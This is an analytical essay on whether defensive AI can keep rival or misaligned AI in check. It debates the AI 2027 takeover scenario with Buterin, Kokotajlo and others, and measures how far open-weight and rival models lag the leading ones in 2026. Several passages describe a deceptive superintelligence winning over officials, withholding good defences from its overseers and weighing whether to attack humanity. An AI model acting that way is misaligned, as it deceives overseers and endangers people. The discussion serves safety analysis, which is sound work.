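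A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when somebody fixes it and users install the fix. In 2026, fixing flaws and installing the fixes was the slow part of defence. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with bugs that Mythos had found. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere, the rush to install fixes seemed to be breaking things itself. Lawfare compares the problem to Covid, which overwhelmed hospitals because cases arrived faster than staff could treat them.

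Many organisations make little effort to keep their security up to date. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that theories of the offence-defence balance assume defenders will invest. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication. Such companies have often been safe because there were too few skilled attackers to target them, and AI removes that protection. Murphy and Stone also cite earlier work showing that small organisations, which often include providers of critical infrastructure, lack money for security. Services that people need to survive may well be poorly defended as a result.

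### Will anyone build the defences in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, raised this problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. If defensive AI always stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, why was there no AI, built in advance, to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged? He added that even after Covid, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. He had not yet read Buterin's post and was questioning the general hope that defences will keep pace.

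Buterin partly anticipated this. He agrees that installing many of his countermeasures quickly would be unrealistic in today's world, where "humans are slow and lazy". But in the world of AI 2027, he expects the second-best AI to install the filters while the best one builds its factories.

The Firefox case supports Buterin in one respect, since it shows that people sometimes build a defence in advance. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws before attackers had general access to a model as good as Mythos. It helped that Anthropic gave Mozilla the tool, that Mozilla owned the code, and that its developers could send the fixes to users over the internet. Cleaning the air in a country's buildings would be harder, because millions of landlords would have to be persuaded.

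The rest of the evidence from 2026 favours Yudkowsky. AI made bugs much easier to find, but progress was then limited by how fast people could review, test and install the fixes. Slashdot reports that one Linux developer gave up some of his reviewing because AI-generated contributions had grown to half of what he saw. Better AI could take over that work too, but only if organisations let it change their most important systems without waiting for a person to check.

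### Persuasion

AI 2027's Agent-5 wins over officials long before it has any robots, so defences such as air filters would come too late. Buterin suggests keeping sources of information varied, so that no single system controls what everyone reads, and giving people their own AI to check what other AIs tell them. A person would then face a superintelligent persuader with the help of a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". His example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's own phone.

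Getting everybody to use such an analyser within a few years would be very difficult. Buterin thinks it may be enough to equip the people who make the important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some company staff. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

A weaker analyser can point out a false statistic or a missing alternative even if it couldn't invent an equally persuasive speech, and its user already wants to know about tricks. But Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about software because a program has a limited number of flaws and a developer can fix each one for good. That reasoning doesn't carry over to persuasion, because nobody can compile a complete list of misleading arguments. If the persuader's best argument is too subtle for the analyser to fault, the analyser may sincerely endorse it.

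Kokotajlo's objection to loyal AIs applies here too: nobody in the scenario could supply an honest analyser in time, and American leaders would be right not to trust one from DeepCent. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story and predicted that Buterin would have trouble with this part.

This objection leaves open whether an honest but slightly weaker analyser would work if people had one. There is little evidence either way, and persuasion is where Buterin's argument relies most on intuition.

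### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin says a full biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, so he asks only that an attack be likely to fail at least in part. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking. The defender's AI therefore doesn't have to be as good as the attacker's, as long as it makes the outcome uncertain.

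How uncertain success must be to deter an attacker depends on how much the attacker values its present position. Suppose an AI values total control at 100, its present position at 90 and complete defeat at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, so defences that reduce that chance from 99 to 60 per cent would deter it. But if it values its present position at only 20, perhaps because it expects people to shut it down soon, the same defences would not deter it.

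The calculation also assumes that the AI is defeated if its attack fails. If an attack kills most people and the survivors can't fight back, the AI has failed only in part and lost almost nothing. Deterrence therefore works only if the survivors can still hurt the attacker. The AI could also wait, as it does in AI 2027, and weaken the defences first.

Kokotajlo accepted part of Buterin's criticism. He said that real events would probably be a lot messier than the scenario, which his team was under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine a drawn-out war instead of one clean strike, but he still thought humanity's position would be grim once its government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

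For any of this to protect more than a small community of enthusiasts, Buterin sets three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including protection against drones and disease, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

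Buterin thinks local control is uncertain. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and AI will force all of them to reorganise. Governments could "get lazy" and all depend on a single contractor such as Palantir, or they could choose technology that different places develop and inspect for themselves. He thinks the other two preconditions are achievable because of the software and persuasion arguments.

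The preconditions depend on one another. If every city bought its drones from one supplier, a single flaw could disable them all, no matter how many police chiefs were nominally in charge. An AI that had won over the national government could have local defences banned as a threat to public order.

### If the AIs build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. Buterin explains how to block each weapon that the scenario mentions, but a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. In the scenario, all the best AIs also belong to one alliance, and defensive technology would have to come from them. If an air filter or a vaccine threatened their plan, they could fail to invent it or make a poor version.

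Demski thought that Buterin's argument requires a world with many more independent powers than AI 2027 describes. Even thousands of leading companies might not be enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. This similarity helps a defender find an attacker's bugs, but it could also lead the defender's AI to share the attacker's loyalties.

Davidson suggested comparing the AI's proposals with those of human experts to catch an AI that withholds good defences. He added that the staff could then retrain it, which might even remove its misalignment. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected to Kokotajlo's comparison of the AI to OpenAI. A few non-profits may have little influence over an AI company, but the government and most of the public together would have a lot. OpenBrain's staff have far more power over their AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI.

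Kokotajlo granted that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted defences and distrusted Agent-5. He had imagined that the company's leaders trust Agent-5 and only a few junior employees are worried. Davidson's method therefore works best where people are already suspicious, and the people at OpenBrain mostly aren't in the scenario.

Some defences are easier to check than others. Engineers can blow smoke at an air filter and count the particles on the other side, without trusting whoever designed it. A small, separate program can check a mathematical proof that a piece of software is secure. A vaccine against diseases that don't exist yet, or an AI that promises to fight on humanity's side, is much harder to test before people need it.

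### Surviving an attack and winning a war

Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's three preconditions could prevent a single strike from killing everyone, but he doesn't think they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the factories of the United States and China.

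Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first precondition is meant to deal with this, since it implies that Consensus-1 would not control every armed force even within the United States. He doubted that local police forces with their own AIs could hold off the national army. It might help more if the army bought AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units, though those systems might still cooperate against humans if they were all misaligned.

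A smaller army can sometimes hold off a larger one. By a military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled a front with ten places where an invader could strike and a required advantage of two to one. Only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. If the defender can station half that maximum at each of the ten places, the invader can't bring enough troops to bear at any of them, however large its army.

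France would be much safer if robot wars worked like this, but the model covers only one round of fighting. A country with far more factories could lose the first wave, replace it and attack again. Missiles are worse for the defender. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 200 out of 1,000, so doubling both sides' arsenals doubles the damage. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible, but far from certain, that enough of them could close off the airspace around a target.

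Kokotajlo's objection is therefore strong for a long war against a much larger economy. Buterin could reply that a defender only needs to be able to inflict enough losses to deter an attack. That reply is stronger if the defender is an American state with its own robot factories than if it is a town with good air filters.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about defence in general. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over any surveillance system built for the hunt. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is available, but he thinks superintelligence calls for an approach similar to the one societies take to murder. They catch murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones.

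### Where a short delay matters most

Having an AI that is a few months behind makes little difference to defenders who rely on air filters they have already installed, but it matters much more when they have to respond to something new.

With software, the dangerous period can be as short as a few days. A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and attackers can exploit that flaw until users install the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested an open-weight model on six consecutive Firefox releases and found a working attack on all six. Each attack took less than two days, while Firefox sends out updates weekly. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed. The attacker's model was weaker than the best ones available to defenders, but it succeeded against Firefox because the fixes reached users too slowly,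 so a faster update would have protected those users more than a slightly better AI.

Speed also matters once an intruder is inside a network. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales (2025)* models this as a race between getting past each layer of security and getting caught. If an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of ten layers unnoticed, about one attempt in 1,024 gets through all ten. If the defender becomes a little slower and the chance per layer rises to 60 per cent, about one in 165 does, six times as many. The defender can make up for this by adding four more layers, which is expensive but possible. Defenders can also slow everything down, for example by limiting how much data anyone can transfer or by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

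Defenders have the least time against a new disease if they have to invent a treatment after it appears. When cases double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so an AI that finds the cure a month later than its rival could be far too late. But if clean air and quick testing have already cut transmission to less than one new infection per case, cases fall during that month.

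## How far behind the leading AI are its rivals in 2026?

Researchers measure how far behind a company is by testing its best model and finding when the leading model of the time first scored as well. The time between the two results is the *backward-looking gap*. For example, if a follower scores 100 in June and the leader first scored 100 in February, the gap is four months.

The follower may need more or less than four months to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is at 120 in June and the follower reaches 120 the next March. The *forward-looking gap* in June is then nine months, but nobody can know that until March. The forward-looking gap tends to be longer than the backward-looking one when the leader has just made a big jump, and shorter when followers can copy the latest advance quickly. People who hope to defend themselves with the follower's AI would like to know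 the forward-looking gap, but nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

Many of those figures use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which combines results from many *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature have improved by 6 points a year.

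### The leading companies

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead is a little over four months of progress. But eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about level with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes them as the two models that top the index.

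On 10 November, an observer could have estimated OpenAI's lag at four months by converting points into time, or at one day by counting from when a rival first released a model better than OpenAI's best. OpenAI caught up within another week.

Anthropic's five-point lead probably reflected a real difference in capability. Epoch now estimates the odds that one model is more capable than another, and it gives GPT-6 Astra a 99 per cent chance against Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only three points lower in October. But a lead of this size can disappear with the next release.

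Google is close too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169, and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. That was the same score as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier.

In late 2025, the leading AI companies were mostly closer together than in *AI 2027*, where rivals trail the leader by three to nine months. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has 153.5 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released three weeks later, has 153.7. Anthropic was further behind, since its Opus 4.5, also released that November, only matched the three-and-a-half-month-old GPT-5, but by February its Opus 4.6 had overtaken GPT-5.2. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, came within a point of the scores Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months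 earlier.

Which company leads also depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields where it expects AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and AI research itself. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it bad at software engineering. In AI 2027 the leader extends its lead by automating coding and then research, so a company ahead only in those two fields could matter more than one with the best overall score.

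Buterin assumes that rivals will stay close to the leading AI, and the models released in 2026 support that assumption. At least three American companies are within a few months of one another, and their ranking keeps changing.

### Open-weight models

People can keep open-weight models and run them without a company's permission, so the lag between these models and the best closed ones shows how long the public waits for that kind of access to a new ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had sometimes closed completely. In mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

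In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year and found that open-weight models lagged the best models by four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. If the open-weight model won at least 5 per cent of these comparisons, Epoch treated the two as level.

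This rule favors the follower, because a model that loses 94 comparisons out of 100 still counts as having caught up. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5, then eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. Under Epoch's rule, it could also count as level with newer models that scored somewhat higher. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

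Two governments have run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its report, covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

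AISI's range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The result doesn't show how soon open models will match those two.

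The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and found that it matched Opus 4.6 in hacking but only matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

By October 2026 Z.ai had a successor model, GLM-5.3, that scored 160 on a hacking version of Epoch's index. That score is between those of GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April), so Barry put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview, at 165, and the best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

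The most recent estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is also the shortest. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, another testing company. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

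Researchers disagree partly because they measure the lag at different dates. AISI compares release dates. Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already some weeks old. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Counted to the end of August, the same scores would give a lag of about four to six months, which is close to AISI's result. Raschka measures the lag both ways for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and has fallen another day behind each day since.

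| Estimate | Ability | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Every day from January to May, averaged | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Release of the open model | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Release of the open model | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 December | 93 days |

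The choice of tests matters more. Public benchmarks publish their questions, so developers can train a model on similar ones or keep adjusting it until its score rises, while private benchmarks keep their questions secret. The lag on either kind can be measured as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such cases, the lag in the first half of 2026 was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

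Epoch AI has also noticed that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. If so, the gap of eight to ten months measured on private tests is more accurate for a defender, whose problems are unlikely to resemble a published test. That gap may be somewhat too high, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose set-ups can make a model perform slightly worse. Some supposedly private questions have also reached the developers of closed models, which would make those models reach high scores before their abilities warrant it.

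Results from practical work also suggest that the general indexes overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. When Hong repeated the test in November with two closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

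The lag also differs by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind in September. This is longer than the four-month lag in general ability, but one test with 60 photographs is weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It shrank on AISI's hacking tests and grew slightly on Epoch's general index. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, it has grown on both kinds since January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap repeatedly widens when a leading company finds a new way to improve its models, then narrows as the others work out what it did. They divide the years since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that open models took half as long in each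 new era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it.

This is one of the few forward-looking measurements, and it favours the followers. But it covers only three eras, and so only two halvings, and the closed model that began an era is usually no longer the best by the time somebody matches it.

### The models nobody outside can test

All these figures compare models that developers have released or let others test, but companies also have models that only their own staff use. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that closed developers may have reached a given score privately before releasing a model that good, so the real gap could be larger than the public one.

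The leader's real lead can be larger than the gap between public releases, depending on how long each developer waits to release a finished model. Suppose the leader waits three months and a follower waits one. If the follower's release comes four months after the leader's, the follower finished its model six months after the leader did. If both wait equally long, the gap between releases equals the real lead.

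The near-tie of November 2026 is a sign of such hidden models. Nobody trains a model like GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so OpenAI must have had it, or something close to it, when Fable 5.2 came out. The public scores overstated the gap then because the follower had the hidden model, but the leader could also have one. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before the public got it, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Mozilla and others while withholding it from general use. Outsiders know about these delays only because the companies announced them.

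This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone using the 2026 figures to judge AI 2027, because OpenBrain wins with AIs it hasn't released. Two companies could have equally good public models while one used a much better private model to speed up its research. Competition for customers gives a company a reason to release its best model, but this reason weakens if the model is worth more for research than as a product.

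*Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones. To enforce such a rule, a government would have to know when a company finished a model, and none of the public comparisons include that date. A 90-day wait would also be nearly as long as the lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a follower that didn't have to wait could use the time to catch up.

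### What the gaps would show in a speed-up

Raschka's figures already include a small example of the gap in ability growing while the gap in months stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo and scores 14 points more on his index. Fable 5.2 is also about three months ahead of Kimi, but it scores 31 points more because the frontier jumped in November.

Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, which could be a sign that AI is beginning to speed up AI research. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is only one data point. If the frontier started rising five times as fast, at 70 points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 23 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, which came out 15 months apart.

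The backward-looking gap would also be slow to show the change. It can't grow by more than one day per day, because even a follower that stops improving stays at a level the leader passed on a fixed date. In AI 2027's nine-month takeoff, a follower three months behind at the beginning could be at most twelve months behind at the end, even if it would need decades to catch up.

The difference in points has no such limit, so it would be a better warning, but only while the tests are hard enough to separate the models. Epoch has the leading models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. Several of them win more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty, so they look about equally good. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's two best models of October won 17 and 20 per cent of games, and the others won almost none.

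Equal scores also don't measure how many copies each side can run. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. AI 2027 gives almost the same shares for August 2027. A Chinese company whose model equalled Fable 5.2 would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

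## What did DeepSeek-R1 and later Chinese open models show about catching up?

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and explained very little about how the model was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on several tests. DeepSeek published its training method and let anyone download the weights. Open models had caught up four months after the o1 preview, and about six weeks after OpenAI released the full version in December.

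Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had already trained to predict text. They improved it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A simple program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, or ran code on test cases, and rewarded the correct answers.

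The training then scored each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58, so the model moves strongly towards the few attempts that worked. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computing power because it doesn't need the second model, of similar size, that the usual method uses to estimate how good each answer is.

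DeepSeek trained this first version, R1-Zero, without showing it examples of how to reason. During training its answers grew longer and it began checking its own work. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in several stages, adding written examples and rewards for helpful answers.

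R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 per cent for o1. The competition has 30 questions, so the difference is less than a fifth of a question. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists similarly small leads for R1 on another mathematics test (97.3 to 96.4) and on fixing real software bugs (49.2 to 48.9), and adds that o1 stayed ahead on other tests.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers R1-Zero, R1 and the preparation of some training examples. The two main training runs took less than twelve days on 512 chips. The total leaves out salaries, trial runs on a smaller model and the training of V3-Base, which DeepSeek had earlier priced at about $5.6 million, 19 times as much. So $294,000 was the cost of adding reasoning to a strong model, and only a company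 that already had such a model could have done it for that amount.

### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had given it little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they think two models from the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its money.

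Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in mid-July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3-Base. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's tests and trailed only the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that in late 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more.

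"Weeks" was generous. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and five weeks later K3 still hadn't matched it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4). Developers choose which results to advertise, but outside testing gave similar results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

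R1 and K3.1 Pro were each made by applying more reinforcement learning to a model the developer already had. This is much faster than training a new model from scratch, which helps explain how a follower can close most of a gap within a few months. Overtaking the leader has been harder. Chinese models have reached the top five on LMArena, which ranks models by user votes, but the State of AI Report found that none had taken first place overall.

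### How followers copy a leader

The simplest way to catch up is to read what others have published. After January 2025, any developer with a good base model could follow DeepSeek's published method. Leading developers used to be nearly as open. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown compare the two releases and conclude that new methods now spread mainly when researchers change employers. Methods also spread through leaks and independent discovery.

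A company that releases a product reveals something to its competitors even if it explains nothing. Once OpenAI released o1, every competitor knew that a model could perform better by reasoning at length, and could compare its own models' answers with o1's.

*Distillation* is more direct. One company trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Guo and colleagues did this openly with their own model, R1, by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples produced during R1's development. The small models became strong at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own.

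Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, they would cost about $86,000 to generate. A company distilling a rival's model would probably have to spend more, since rivals often hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Even so, it would spend much less than it costs to discover the method.

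### The accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Guo and colleagues reply in their paper that V3-Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly, but say they did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the last phase of V3-Base's training.

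The American government made a stronger accusation in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). He also said Moonshot had built a special platform for distilling American models (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026).

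China rejected the US claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, The News International reported in *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes a joking reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xia. He said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness world record.

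Xia's dates are off, because Fable 5 launched on 9 June, which left Moonshot 36 days. That is still far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. But a company could have the large model ready and use a rival's answers only in the final stages of training, where DeepSeek's main runs took less than twelve days. The timing therefore doesn't settle whether Moonshot did this. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and credited K3 with technical innovations of its own.

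How Moonshot reached K3's level matters for Buterin's hope that rivals will stay close. If Moonshot got there on its own, it could probably keep improving without American models to learn from. If it relied heavily on Fable 5, it will stay close only as long as Anthropic sells access to its best models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Followers also benefit from falling costs. Training a program to recognise 93 per cent of the images in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. As chips and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the *access effect*.

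The same improvements also help the leader. A given budget buys a better model every year (the *performance effect*), so the company with the largest budget keeps reaching new abilities first. An ability that only the leader has this year may reach a mid-sized company next year and a hobbyist some years later, but by then the leader has newer ones.

They describe one case in which followers catch up completely, when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them in any useful way. They also warn that a small advantage can matter a great deal where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a lawsuit or high-speed trading. A takeover attempt would be a contest of this kind, so having last year's abilities might not help the defenders much.

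How long the access effect takes depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold each year. They first used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much ability extra computing power adds. Then they measured how much frontier models had improved beyond what extra computing power explained.

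At that rate, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 in a year, or about 1.8 (the cube root of 6) in four months. A follower with a sixth of the leader's computing power would therefore reach the same ability a year late if it had to wait for better algorithms.

But followers also buy more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the follower's computing power grows that fast too, its effective computing power rises 30-fold a year, and it reaches the leader's earlier level in only about six months. It never closes the gap, because the leader's effective computing power grows just as fast.

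The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no yearly gain to a 50-fold gain, depending mostly on which Llama family they use. The table shows how long a follower with a sixth of the leader's computing power would lag behind at several rates of yearly gain.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Delay from algorithms alone | Delay if the follower's computing power also grows fivefold a year |
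|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15 months | 7 months |
| 6-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 20-fold | 7 months | 5 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 4 months |

Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Every lag in the table is longer, so either Moonshot trained with far more than a sixth of the leader's computing power or copying helped it catch up. More efficient algorithms and more chips could by themselves explain the lag of eight to ten months on private tests. Copying may therefore have improved Chinese models' results on public tests more than their general ability.

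Smaller developers may also gain less from each discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that saves 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this and assumed equal gains at every size. If a year's discoveries make the leader's training six times as efficient but the follower's only four times, a follower with a sixth of the computing power needs 15 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's current level.

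### What chip limits can do

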